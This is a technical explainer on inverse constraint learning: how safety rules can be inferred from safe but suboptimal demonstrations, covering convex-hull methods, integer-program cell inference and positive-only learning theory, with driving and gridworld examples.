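# What safe but suboptimal demonstrations reveal about safety constraints

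## The inference problem: from safe behaviour to safety constraints

Inverse constraint learning is the problem of inferring the rules that limited someone's behaviour from records of that behaviour. It is a branch of learning from demonstration, in which a machine (the learner) picks up a skill from examples supplied by a person or policy (the demonstrator) instead of from a written specification. A constraint is a rule that limits which behaviour is allowed whatever the task, so a learner that recovers one can in principle apply it to tasks the demonstrator never attempted.

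Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use driving as their main illustration in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Drivers have different destinations and tastes, but they all keep a proper distance from other cars and stay in the correct lane. Suppose a learner has recordings of one such driver on a few dozen routes. The driver always follows the rules but drives inefficiently, missing turnings, staying in the slow lane and taking longer routes out of habit. The learner isn't given the rules, so it has to infer them from the recordings and then obey them on a route the driver never took.

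The recordings provide evidence about both what the rules permit and what they forbid. If the driver never breaks a rule, then the rules permit everything the driver did. If the driver passed up a quicker way to the same place, a rule may have forbidden it. But the driver may also have passed it up out of habit or inattention, and the recordings can look the same in either case.

Some safety rules are easy to write down, such as a limit on the torque in a robot's joints, but others are not. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that a friend who makes toast in your kitchen will not break your plates, although you never mentioned plates. A rule of that sort is hard to formalise, and easy to forget because any human helper would take it for granted. Rules can also change with circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey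 on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a highway, where a small gap between cars is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather but not at speed in bad weather.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential choice. At each step the agent is in a state *s* (for a car: position, speed, surrounding traffic), takes an action *a*, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. Those probabilities are the dynamics. A policy π gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Every step yields a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and the agent tries to maximise the expected total, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps:

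G(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function *c*(*s*, *a*) and a threshold ξ, or several such pairs. The expected cumulative cost of a policy has the same form as its expected reward, and the policy is safe if that cost stays within the threshold:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ

The safe set contains every policy that passes this test for every cost function. Control engineers also use "cost" for what a task is meant to minimise, such as time or fuel. That is reward with its sign flipped and has nothing to do with safety. It appears below as "task cost".

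J looks like an awkward function of the policy, since a change in how the driver acts now alters which situations come up later. Counting visits makes it simple. The occupancy measure μ(*s*, *a*) of a policy is the expected number of times, with the same discounting, that the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a*. Each such visit at time *t* adds γᵗ *c*(*s*, *a*) to the total, so collecting the terms that belong to the same pair gives

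J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) · c(s, a), summing over all pairs (s, a).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted steps of an endless journey add up to 10. If tailgating costs 1 per step and everything else costs 0, a driver whose discounted tailgating time is 2.5 has an expected cost of 2.5. The driver is safe if the threshold is 3 but unsafe if it is 2.

Liu and colleagues stress that the cost is linear in the occupancy measure, not in the policy itself. This matters when combining policies. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes mixing two policies by tossing a weighted coin once at the start and following the chosen policy throughout. The mixture's occupancy measure is the weighted average of the two policies' occupancy measures, so by linearity its cost is the weighted average of their costs. A mixture of two safe policies is therefore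 safe, and the convex-hull method in the next section relies on this. The averaging argument does not cover tossing the coin again at every step, which produces a different policy.

With continuous speeds and positions, there are infinitely many state-action pairs to count, so learners usually describe each pair by a short list of features **f**(*s*, *a*). In Abbeel and Ng's driving example, these include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. The feature expectations **f**(π) are the average discounted totals of these features under a policy, and the learner can estimate them from recorded trips. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, *c*(*s*, *a*) = φ · **f**(*s*, *a*), then J(π) = φ · **f**(π), which is linear in the feature expectations. For a finite set of states and actions, this assumption loses no generality, because the occupancy measure can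 itself serve as the feature expectations. In other cases, it limits which costs the learner can represent. For example, a learner whose features leave out the weather cannot represent a following distance that depends on it.

### Hard constraints and limits on expected cost

A hard constraint, such as "never enter the oncoming lane", must hold at every step, unlike a rule such as "keep the average risk low". Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write it as the condition that a constraint function stays at or below zero, with probability 1, at each moment. A hard constraint can also be expressed in the constrained Markov decision process by giving forbidden states a cost of 1 and all others a cost of 0, and setting the threshold to 0. Because no cost is negative, the expected total is zero only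 if the agent has no chance of ever entering a forbidden state.

When the threshold is above the minimum possible cost, the constraint limits only the average cost. If nine trips each have a cost of 1 and a tenth has a cost of 15, the average is 2.4, which is within a limit of 3 even though the tenth trip's cost is five times that limit. A learner can therefore infer less from one safe trip than it could under a hard constraint, where the trip would show that every state along it is safe. Under a limit on expected cost, the trip may include things that a safe policy can do only occasionally, so the learner can treat only the demonstrator's policy as a whole as safe, including how often it does each thing.

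### Safe, optimal and suboptimal demonstrations

A demonstration is safe if it satisfies the true constraint. A safe demonstration is optimal if no other safe behaviour does better at the task, and suboptimal otherwise. A driver who refuses to cut across a pedestrian square arrives later than one who does, but this delay does not count as suboptimality because cutting across violates the constraint.

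There are two common ways to specify how far a demonstrator falls short of the best safe behaviour. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses a bound δ, which means that the demonstration's task cost is at least that of the best safe behaviour and at most (1+δ) times as much. With δ = 0.1, the task cost may be up to 10 per cent higher than necessary. The other way is to assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which picks each safe policy π with probability proportional to exp(β · G(π)), so better policies are exponentially more likely. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows its choice approaches the best safe policy.

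Both descriptions allow the demonstrator to make mistakes only in performing the task. The driver may waste time, with or without a limit, but never breaks a rule. That is a strong assumption about people, since the inattention that makes a driver miss a turning can also make them follow too closely. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008), which modelled real driving, describes such data as "inherently noisy and imperfect", and those imperfections could include unsafe driving. The arguments that follow assume, rather than prove, that the demonstrations are safe.

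### Where the problem came from

Inferring goals from behaviour is an older problem than inferring constraints. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which performance measures would make a given control law for a linear system optimal. Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, credit his work as the foundation of this line of research, called inverse optimal control. Ng and Russell (2000) later took up a similar question in machine learning. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they set out to extract a reward function from observed optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process, and found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. A recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still presents the problem as inherently ill-posed for that reason. Abbeel and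 Ng partly avoided the difficulty by showing that a learner can perform about as well as the expert by matching feature expectations, even if it never finds the true reward. They also allowed for an expert who tries to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding".

A safety rule learned as a penalty in the reward may fail when the task changes. Liu and colleagues give a small example. The shortest path earns 10 and passes through a certain state, the second shortest earns 9 and avoids it, and the expert always takes the second. Either a ban on the state or a penalty slightly larger than 1, say 1.1, would explain this choice. In a new task where the second path earns only 8.8, the ban still keeps the learner out of the state. Under the penalty, however, the shortest path is worth 10 − 1.1 = 8.9, so the learner takes it and enters the state it was supposed to avoid.

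Inference is harder when the constraint limits expected cost. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some constrained problems, every reward function that inverse reinforcement learning could return also has unsafe optimal policies. For example, suppose a one-step task offers a fast manoeuvre with reward 1 and safety cost 1, and a slow one with neither, and expected cost is capped at 0.5. The best safe policy is to go fast half the time. A reward function that makes this policy optimal without a constraint must value the two manoeuvres equally, so always going fast is also optimal, even though it exceeds the cap. Lindner and colleagues also show that a single penalty that works for all tasks may not exist, even when the learner knows the rewards. Kim and colleagues avoid this second problem by letting the weight on the learned constraint vary from task to task.

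Most work on recovering constraints as such dates from 2018 onwards, though roboticists had earlier learned particular geometric constraints, or constraints for one task at a time. Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning a constraint shared across tasks. Their central idea was that if a demonstration is optimal, any trajectory that scores better on the task's objective and obeys all the known rules must break an unknown one. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system for controlling robots through language, still uses this inference, simulating random inputs and labelling the better-scoring trajectories as violations. Meanwhile, Scobee and Sastry, and others after them, adapted the probabilistic methods of inverse reinforcement learning to constraints, and this branch became known as inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

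### What the learner knows

Methods differ most in what they take as given, and four things matter.

If the learner doesn't know the reward, it cannot tell whether a demonstrator gave up reward to satisfy a constraint or simply preferred to act that way. A driver who avoids the motorway, for example, may be following a rule or may like the coast road. Many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations and, according to Liu and colleagues, this is why most methods assume that the learner can observe the reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) make the same assumption in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, where the learner sees rewards but neither the constraints nor the safety costs.

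The dynamics show which actions the demonstrator could have taken but didn't. For example, a car that did not turn sharply at high speed may have been unable to. The form of the constraint (a set of grid cells, a weighted sum of features, a neural network) determines how far evidence about one situation applies to others. The degree of suboptimality, δ or β, determines how strongly a forgone gain suggests a constraint.

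| Work | Task reward or cost | Dynamics | Form of the constraint | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | known | known | unsafe cells in a known space | safe, within a bound δ of the best |
| Kim and colleagues | known | learner can train policies in the environment | a known class that contains the true constraint | safe, not necessarily optimal |
| Lindner and colleagues | unknown | need not be known | weighted sum of known features | safe; near-optimal only for the convergence results |
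| Zhang and colleagues | known in the main setting | learned from the demonstrations | neural network, or a formula with unknown parameters | safe and locally optimal |

Every method in the table has at least one demanding requirement. Lindner and colleagues do not need the reward, but they need the right features. Zhang and colleagues do not need the dynamics or a formula for the constraint, but they need demonstrations that no small safe change would improve. The driver with bad habits does not provide such demonstrations.

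### The shortcut

The rest of this discussion uses one small example. A demonstrator travels from a start to a goal by a route with a task cost of 12 (in minutes, say). The vehicle could have taken a shortcut between the same two points, with a task cost of 10, without breaking any rule the learner already knows. The learner knows both task costs and that the demonstrator is safe. The unknown constraint is a hard one, a set of forbidden places.

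The route of cost 12 therefore contains no forbidden places, however lazy or distracted the demonstrator was. If the demonstrator always takes the lowest-cost safe route, then at least one place on the shortcut is forbidden, though the learner cannot yet tell which. But if the demonstrator sometimes wastes a couple of minutes, the shortcut may be safe, and how much waste it takes to undo the inference depends on δ or β.

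## What safety alone shows to be permitted

Suppose the learner knows that the demonstrator is safe but knows nothing about how well it performs the task. The demonstrator may waste any amount of time, so its failure to take a shortcut is not evidence that the shortcut is unsafe, even if the shortcut would have saved two hours. The learner can draw conclusions only from what the demonstrator did.

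### Hard constraints

Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and give each an unknown value, 1 if forbidden and 0 if permitted. A safe demonstration gives one equation, in which the values of the cells along it add up to 0. Since no value is negative, each of those cells must be 0 and is therefore permitted. Their full method also has conditions that require some cells to be forbidden, but those conditions need a limit on the demonstrator's suboptimality, and here there is no such limit.

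The demonstrations don't show whether the unvisited cells are permitted. Any set of unvisited cells could be exactly the set of forbidden cells. The demonstrator never entered any of them, so the demonstrations would still be safe, and a demonstrator who may waste any amount of time could have produced them. If there are ten cells and the demonstrator visited four, 2⁶ = 64 constraints are consistent with the demonstrations, ranging from no forbidden cells to all six unvisited cells being forbidden. In the shortcut example, any place that lies only on the shortcut could be permitted or forbidden.

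The learner can still make trips that nobody demonstrated. A hard constraint on places applies to one place at a time, so a trip that follows one demonstrated route, switches to another where they cross, and ends at a third destination is safe throughout. This holds only if the state includes everything the rule depends on. If the rule concerns speed as well as position, the demonstrator has shown only that a place is permitted at the speed they were going. Cell size also matters, because a route may clip one corner of a cell and the learner then marks the whole cell as permitted, including ground the demonstrator never covered.

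### Limits on expected cost

Splicing routes together stops being safe when the constraint limits expected cost. Lindner and colleagues give an example with one state, two actions and a discount factor of 0, so only the first step counts. Each action has its own cost function, which is 1 for that action and 0 for the other, and both thresholds are ½. The only safe policy takes each action half the time. Someone watching a safe demonstrator will see both actions, but a learner that infers that either one is permitted and always takes it will have an expected cost of 1 under that action's cost function, twice the threshold.

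A rare visit to a state-action pair is weak evidence that the pair has a low cost. If costs are never negative, the pair's contribution to the total cost, μ(*s*, *a*) · *c*(*s*, *a*), cannot exceed ξ, so *c*(*s*, *a*) ≤ ξ / μ(*s*, *a*). If γ = 0.9 and the demonstrator visits the pair with an occupancy of 0.1, out of a possible 10, the cost per visit could be as high as 10ξ, and a policy that stayed there forever could have a total cost of 100ξ. This bound alone shows that staying there forever is safe only if the demonstrator also stayed there forever.

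The same goes for whole trajectories. In the driving simulation that Lindner and colleagues use, the constraint allows collisions in up to 5 per cent of steps. A recording of a driver who is safe by that standard may contain a crash, and a learner that copied it on every trip would be unsafe.

### The convex-hull construction

Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), therefore uses how often the demonstrators do things rather than single events. It allows any number of demonstrators who share a constraint but may have different rewards. The method has four steps.

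1. Compute the feature expectations **f**(πᵢ) of each demonstrator πᵢ. With *d* features, each demonstrator becomes a point in *d*-dimensional space.
2. Form the convex hull of these points, which consists of all their weighted averages Σ λᵢ **f**(πᵢ), where the weights λᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. The inferred safe set *S* contains every policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull.
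3. Describe the hull by linear inequalities, one for each of its flat faces. An inequality *A*ⱼ · **x** ≤ *b*ⱼ becomes an inferred cost function *A*ⱼ · **f**(*s*, *a*) with threshold *b*ⱼ.
4. Add the new task's reward and solve the resulting constrained Markov decision process with any standard algorithm.

The safety theorem says that every policy in *S* satisfies the true constraint. The proof rests on the linearity of expected cost. Let φ be the weights of a true cost function and ξ its threshold, neither of which the learner knows. For a policy π in *S*,

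J(π) = φ · **f**(π) = Σ λᵢ φ · **f**(πᵢ) = Σ λᵢ J(πᵢ) ≤ Σ λᵢ ξ = ξ.

The inequality holds because every demonstrator is safe and no weight is negative, and the last step holds because the weights add up to 1. The same argument works for each true cost function, however many there are. Geometrically, the true safe set is convex, so it contains the convex hull of any points inside it.

The proof does not use rewards, so a safe demonstrator who dawdles or takes pointless detours shows what is permitted as well as an efficient one does. But if the demonstrations lack variety, their feature expectations lie close together and the hull is small. With only one demonstrator, the hull is a single point, so the learner must match that demonstrator's feature expectations exactly.

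The inferred inequalities do not include the dynamics either, so they stay valid when the environment changes. They limit how much of each feature a policy may accumulate, as the true constraint does. But the new environment may not have any policy inside the hull.

In practice, Lindner and colleagues adjust the construction for numerical reasons. They add demonstrators one at a time, always taking the point furthest from the current hull, and stop when the remaining points are close to it. This makes the hull slightly smaller, so safety is unaffected. When the points lie on a line or plane within the larger space, the method also allows a small tolerance around it. This tolerance admits policies just outside the hull, to which the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

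### A two-feature example

Let the features be lane changes and shoulder checks, and suppose that three safe drivers have feature expectations (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The first driver never changes lane, the second makes two lane changes for every check, and the third makes two checks for every lane change. Write *x* for lane changes and *y* for checks. The hull is a triangle, described by three inequalities:

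x − 2y ≤ 0,  y − 2x ≤ 0,  x + y ≤ 3.

The point (1, 1) satisfies all three. It is the average of the three drivers' points, so any policy with these feature expectations is safe, even though no driver behaved that way.

The point (1, 0) breaks the first inequality, even though it is lower than the safe point (2, 1) on both features. It describes a driver who changes lane without looking. The true rule could require at least one check for every two lane changes, which all three drivers obey and (1, 0) violates. The cost function for this rule assigns 1 to a lane change and −2 to a check, with a threshold of 0. (If costs must not be negative, adding the same constant to the cost of every step and raising the threshold to match keeps the same policies safe.) But the only rule could instead be *x* + *y* ≤ 3, in which case (1, 0) is safe, and the three drivers provide no evidence either way.

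The answer changes with different features. Suppose that *x* is time spent above the speed limit and *y* is time spent too close to another car. More of either never makes driving safer, so the weights φ₁ and φ₂ in any plausible cost function are nonnegative. The cost of (1, 0) is then φ₁, which is at most 2φ₁ + φ₂, the cost of the safe point (2, 1). Under this assumption, the learner can accept every point whose *x* and *y* are both no greater than those of some point in the triangle. Among points with nonnegative coordinates, these form the region *x* ≤ 2, *y* ≤ 2, *x* + *y* ≤ 3, which has an area of 3.5, compared with 1.5 for the triangle.

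Lindner and colleagues don't assume this, and they prove that without some extra assumption the hull is the largest set the learner can guarantee to be safe. For any policy outside it, some cost functions and thresholds make that policy unsafe and all the demonstrators safe. The inequalities that define the hull are one example, since the demonstrators satisfy all of them and a policy outside the hull violates at least one.

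Even knowing that the demonstrators were optimal doesn't help if the learner doesn't know what they were optimising. They might have been indifferent between all outcomes, in which case every safe policy would be optimal.

### Estimating the points from recordings

The theorem treats each demonstrator's feature expectations as known, but a learner has to estimate them by averaging recordings. The dangerous error is to overestimate a demonstrator's cost. If the recorded trips happen to contain more tailgating than is usual for the driver, the estimated point lies too far out, and the hull extends too far as a result.

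Lindner and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case. Given enough recorded trips per demonstrator, no policy in the estimated hull exceeds any threshold by more than a margin ε, except with a small probability *p*. The number of trips in their statement is too low in some cases, because the proof leaves out a square when it applies a standard result, McDiarmid's inequality. It is easy to repair. If each step costs between 0 and 1, a trip's discounted total is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and Hoeffding's inequality then shows that it is enough to have

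N ≥ ln(nk / p) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

trips from each of *k* demonstrators, where *n* is the number of true cost functions.

For one driver, one cost function, γ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.05, 36 recorded trips give a margin of about 2, when the worst possible total cost is 10. Reducing the margin to 0.5 takes about 600 trips. So if the constraint is a limit on expected cost and the learner assumes nothing more, a few dozen recorded trips support only a loose guarantee.

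A learner can also avoid the margin by drawing a confidence region around each estimated point and keeping only what lies in the hull for every possible position of the true points within those regions. This is more cautious, and with few recordings it may leave nothing. Lindner and colleagues say that learning from only one recording per demonstrator requires a further assumption, for example that the environment is deterministic or that each recorded trajectory is safe.

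### Learning from positive examples only

Learning theorists study a more general version of this problem, in which the learner sees members of an unknown set but never sees anything labelled as a non-member. They call the unknown set a concept and the collection of candidate sets a concept class. Here the concept is the true safe set, and each demonstration is a positive example.

*Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth, 1990) defines the closure of a set of examples as the intersection of all concepts in the class that contain them. Every concept that fits the positive examples contains every point in their closure, so those points must be safe. For any point outside the closure, at least one concept that fits the examples excludes it, so the learner cannot be sure that it is safe.

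Both of Lindner and colleagues' results about the hull follow directly. A finite set of linear constraints on feature expectations defines an intersection of half-spaces, and the intersection of all such sets containing the given points is the convex hull of those points. The result for hard constraints also follows, because if any set of places could be the permitted one, the closure of the visited places is just the visited places.

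So how far the learner can go beyond its examples depends on what it assumes about the form of the safe set. For the three drivers:

| Assumed form of the safe set | What (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2) guarantee | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any set of points | the three points | no | no | no |
| any linear constraints | the triangle | yes | no | no |
| linear constraints in which more of a feature is never safer | x ≤ 2, y ≤ 2, x + y ≤ 3 | yes | yes | no |
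| a separate lower and upper limit on each feature | the square from 0 to 2 | yes | yes | yes |

The drivers are the same in every row. If a learner assumes a separate limit on each feature when the true rule restricts the two jointly, it will accept (2, 2), which may be unsafe, and no safe demonstration can reveal the mistake.

A class is closed under intersection if the closure of any examples that fit some concept in the class is itself in the class. The learner can then output the smallest concept that contains its examples. Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, proved that closure under intersection is necessary for a learner that has to answer with a concept from the class and may never include a non-member. To see why, suppose two concepts are in the class but their overlap is not, and all the examples come from the overlap. Either concept could be the true one, so a safe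 answer has to lie inside the overlap. If the overlap is finite and the learner has seen enough examples from it, an accurate answer has to be the whole overlap, which the class doesn't contain.

This difficulty arises even when the learner knows there is exactly one linear constraint. The safe set is then a half-space, but Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) point out in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that the closure of the examples is still their convex hull, which is not a half-space. CoCoRL avoids the difficulty by choosing its answer from a larger class, so it may infer many constraints where there is only one. Helmbold and colleagues note that one can always enlarge a class in this way until it is closed under intersection, though the larger class may be much harder to learn.

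Learning theorists measure that difficulty by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest group of points from which the class can pick out every possible subgroup. According to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), the number of examples needed to learn a class closed under intersection grows in proportion to its VC dimension. Rectangles in the plane have a VC dimension of 4. Polygons with no limit on the number of sides have an infinite VC dimension, because one can place any number of points on a circle and draw a polygon that contains any selection of them and leaves out the rest.

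This limits what a learner can expect from more demonstrations. The hull is safe from the first demonstration. But if the true safe set has very many corners and each demonstration is at a different one, every new demonstration will lie outside the hull of the earlier ones. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull eventually contains the best safe policies, but they have to assume that the number of corners is bounded and that the demonstrators are near-optimal.

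Natarajan conjectured that a learner that must choose its answer from the class would need the class to be closed under intersection, even if a few errors were tolerated. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) disproved this in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*. In their counterexample, the concepts are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, *i*} with *i* at least 3. Once the learner has seen both 1 and 2, only those two numbers are certain to belong to the target concept, but {1, 2} is not in the class. The learner therefore adds a third number, picked at random from *N* candidates, so it includes any particular non-member with a probability of at most 1/*N*.

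This is weak assurance for a safety constraint. The theory measures error by how often a fixed distribution produces points that the learner wrongly accepts, but a planner searches for the highest reward instead of sampling from that distribution. If the learner has wrongly accepted the most rewarding policy, the planner will choose it every time.

### Gridworld and driving experiments

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on simulated demonstrators, so they could compare its results with the true constraints. The simplest test had one state, and each action was a point in *d*-dimensional space. CoCoRL never returned an unsafe action. It needed more demonstrations as the number of dimensions rose, but the number of true constraints made no noticeable difference.

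The gridworld had 10 by 10 cells. Twenty goal cells gave reward, and four constraints limited how often the agent could visit ten other cells. The experiments tested the learned constraints with rewards similar to the demonstrators', with new goals, and in a grid without the random moves that the agent had made 20 per cent of the time during the demonstrations. Across 100 random seeds, CoCoRL returned safe policies in all three settings, and their reward approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew.

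CoCoRL was compared with an idealised imitator, which stored the demonstrators' policies and picked whichever scored best on the new reward. The imitator did exactly as well as CoCoRL on both the old and new goals, but became unsafe when the same actions began to lead to different places. After that change, a stored policy accumulates different amounts of each feature, so it can leave the safe set even though it chooses actions in the same way.

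The driving experiment used a simulated four-way intersection. Each driver wanted to turn left, turn right or go straight, and had personal preferences about speed and heading. The true constraint allowed speeding in at most 20 per cent of steps, driving too close to other cars in 20 per cent, leaving the road in 10 per cent and collisions in 5 per cent. The learner received only these four features. In one test, the demonstrators only turned and the learner had to go straight. In another, the surrounding drivers changed from defensive to aggressive.

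With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL achieved high rewards. When the hull was small, the planning algorithm, which searches randomly, occasionally found no policy inside it. The system then used a default controller that stopped before the intersection and stayed there, which is safe but earns no reward. Every policy the search found inside the hull was safe. Reward penalties learned from the same demonstrations often led to unsafe driving.

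These results support the theorem, but two features of the design made safety easier to achieve. First, the researchers supplied the fallback, stopping, which they already knew was safe at this intersection. Demonstrations don't necessarily show that stopping is safe, and on a motorway it would not be. Second, the demonstrators were optimised for their own rewards, which tends to push them towards the edges of the safe set and enlarge the hull. Drivers with bad habits might provide less variety, and the learner would then spend more time standing still.

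### Can the learner only recombine what it has seen?

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant but object that it treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe. They argue that it prevents meaningful generalisation by forcing the learner to replay what the demonstrators did, and that the learner may do extremely badly on a new task.

The gridworld results partly support this. If the new reward is linear in the features, the best point in the hull is always one of its corners, and every corner is a demonstrator. CoCoRL therefore did no better than an imitator that chose among stored policies. The gridworld features were the occupancies of individual state-action pairs, so every policy in the hull was a blend of the demonstrators' policies.

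Going straight at the intersection is a counterexample, since no demonstrator in that test had done it. CoCoRL managed it because the four features recorded hazards but not direction, so they did not distinguish a careful driver going straight from a careful driver turning. This generalisation came from the researchers, who in effect assumed that direction has no bearing on safety when they chose those features. If "went straight" had been a feature, its value would have been 0 for every demonstrator, and any policy that went straight would have fallen outside the hull.

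Lindner and colleagues' maximality result is the best reply to the objection. Every policy outside the hull violates some constraint that is consistent with the demonstrations, so a learner that goes beyond the hull on the strength of safe demonstrations alone takes a risk it cannot measure. The result doesn't make the learner more useful on a new task, but it does mean that a better algorithm cannot remove the limitation without more information. Kim and colleagues' own method has two further sources of information, the reward that each demonstrator was pursuing and a class of candidate constraints that contains the true one. A learner that knows the reward can work out what the demonstrator could have gained by behaving differently.

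## How forgone gains reveal what is forbidden

If the learner knows the task cost and the demonstrator always takes the safe trajectory with the lowest cost, the learner can infer what is forbidden from the trajectories the demonstrator didn't take. Any trajectory between the same start and goal that has a lower cost than the demonstration and obeys every rule the learner already knows must break the unknown constraint. If it were safe, the demonstrator would have taken it or another safe trajectory with an even lower cost.

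The shortcut must have a strictly lower cost than the demonstrated route. If its cost were 12, the same as the demonstrated route's, instead of 10, an optimal demonstrator could take either, and the choice would not reveal whether the shortcut is forbidden. The learner also needs an accurate model of the dynamics, or it may mistake a steering limit for a safety rule.

### From cheaper trajectories to forbidden cells

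Chou and colleagues built an algorithm on this inference in 2018. It first collects trajectories that obey the known rules and have a lower cost than the demonstration. A trajectory is a list of states and actions, so it can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space, and the lower-cost trajectories form a region of that space. The algorithm samples this region with a random walk called hit-and-run. The walk starts from the demonstration, picks a random direction, finds the stretch of that line inside the region, jumps to a random point on the stretch, and repeats. In the long run, its samples cover the region evenly. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the region is an ellipsoid (before any limits on the controls), and a quadratic equation gives the two ends of each stretch. In harder cases, the algorithm has to search for them.

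The second stage looks for a constraint that fits. Each grid cell *z* again has an unknown value O(*z*), 1 for forbidden and 0 for permitted, and the values must now meet two kinds of condition:

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells on each demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells on each cheaper trajectory

The first condition comes from the previous section, and the second brings in optimality. Finding whole-number values that meet all the conditions is an integer program, a standard type of problem with good solvers.

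Suppose the shortcut passes through three cells, A, B and C, that the demonstrated route doesn't touch. The second condition is then O(A) + O(B) + O(C) ≥ 1, which rules out only one of the eight possible assignments, the one in which all three cells are permitted. If another safe demonstration passes through A and C, then O(A) and O(C) must both be 0, so B must be forbidden.

A solver returns one assignment that fits, but there are usually many, so the third stage tests which cells are forbidden in all of them. For each unvisited cell, it uses the solver to check whether any assignment still fits if that cell is permitted. If none does, the cell must be forbidden. Before the second demonstration, B could be permitted because A or C could be the forbidden cell. After the second demonstration, no assignment fits with B permitted, so B must be forbidden.

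On a plain grid, with no assumption about the shape of the forbidden region, this test shows that a cell is certainly forbidden exactly when the learner has found a lower-cost trajectory in which every other cell was visited in the demonstrations. This is because permitting that cell and forbidding every other unvisited cell satisfies every condition unless such a trajectory exists.

### Changing one waypoint at a time

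Most trajectories that score better than the demonstration reveal little about which cells are forbidden, because they pass through many cells that no demonstration visited. If a sampled trajectory passes through only one such cell, that cell must be forbidden, which rules out half of the possible constraints. If it passes through ten, at least one of them must be forbidden, which rules out only one in 1,024 of the ways of labelling them.

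Chou and colleagues vary only a short piece of the demonstration, ideally one waypoint, and hold the rest fixed. Suppose that a vehicle moves at most 1.5 units per step, that the task cost is the length of the path, and that a demonstration includes the waypoints (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The two steps have a total length of about 2.83. Moving the middle waypoint to (1, 0) reduces this to 2 without changing the rest of the route. Every other waypoint belongs to the demonstration and is permitted, so (1, 0) must be forbidden.

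This works only if lowering the cost of one piece lowers the cost of the whole trajectory. That is true when the total cost is the sum of the step costs, but it can fail for other costs. The dynamics can also leave the learner with nothing to vary. For example, a heavy vehicle may have only one sequence of controls that takes it from the waypoint before the piece to the waypoint after it in the time allowed. As a result, less of the constraint tends to be learnable for systems that are hard to steer.

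### Only the outer shell

Even with unlimited demonstrations, the learner can never be sure about some states. Chou and colleagues prove that if the system moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, a learner that assumes nothing about the forbidden region's shape can be certain a state is forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the region's edge.

To be certain that a state is forbidden, the learner needs a trajectory that does better on the task objective and on which every other state is known to be safe. The states just before and after the forbidden state are then outside the forbidden region. Each is at most one step from the forbidden state, so that state is at most one step inside the region.

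For a forbidden square 10 metres across and a vehicle that moves 1 metre per step, the outer ring covers 36 of the 100 square metres. The other 64 stay uncertain forever, but a learner that knew the entire ring could still keep out of the square, because a vehicle that starts outside and moves at most 1 metre per step cannot reach the interior without first landing in the ring. This does not hold for a faster vehicle, which could jump past the ring.

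The theorem gives only an upper limit, though, and the learner may be unable to learn much of the ring. Path length is a particularly uninformative cost. Suppose a point lies just inside the long straight side of a thick forbidden block. A trajectory that enters the block only at this point must leave the safe ground alongside and then return to it. The straight line between the places where it leaves and returns runs along the safe side and is shorter. The demonstrator was already free to take that line, so the detour into the block is never a forgone gain. Shortest-path demonstrations along the side therefore cannot show that the ground beyond it is forbidden, however many there are.

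Demonstrations can reveal a forbidden corner, because a vehicle that goes round it gives up the distance it would save by cutting across. They can also reveal a wall one cell thick on a grid, because a trajectory can cross the wall with only one state inside it, and a demonstrator who walks round the end gives up that shorter route. In Chou and colleagues' test with a U-shaped forbidden region, the cells marked as certainly forbidden covered much less than the true region, and none lay along the long straight edges.

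As the time step shrinks, so does the ring, and for a continuous path only the boundary can be learned. Recording the path as a series of grid cells makes some of the interior learnable again, but it can introduce mistakes. The trajectory may break the rule between two recorded points, and the program then marks a permitted recorded cell as forbidden. Cells that contain both safe and unsafe ground cause a similar error. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019) therefore revised the guarantee in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*. For a system that moves in discrete steps, every cell marked as certain is forbidden if no cell straddles the boundary. Otherwise the marked cells may extend beyond the forbidden region by up to the radius of a cell. For a simulated car that moves continuously, the margin must also cover the distance travelled during the sampled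 piece. In one of their experiments the margin was 8.2 units on a map about 8 units across, so the guarantee ruled out almost no errors, and the learner did mark some safe cells as forbidden.

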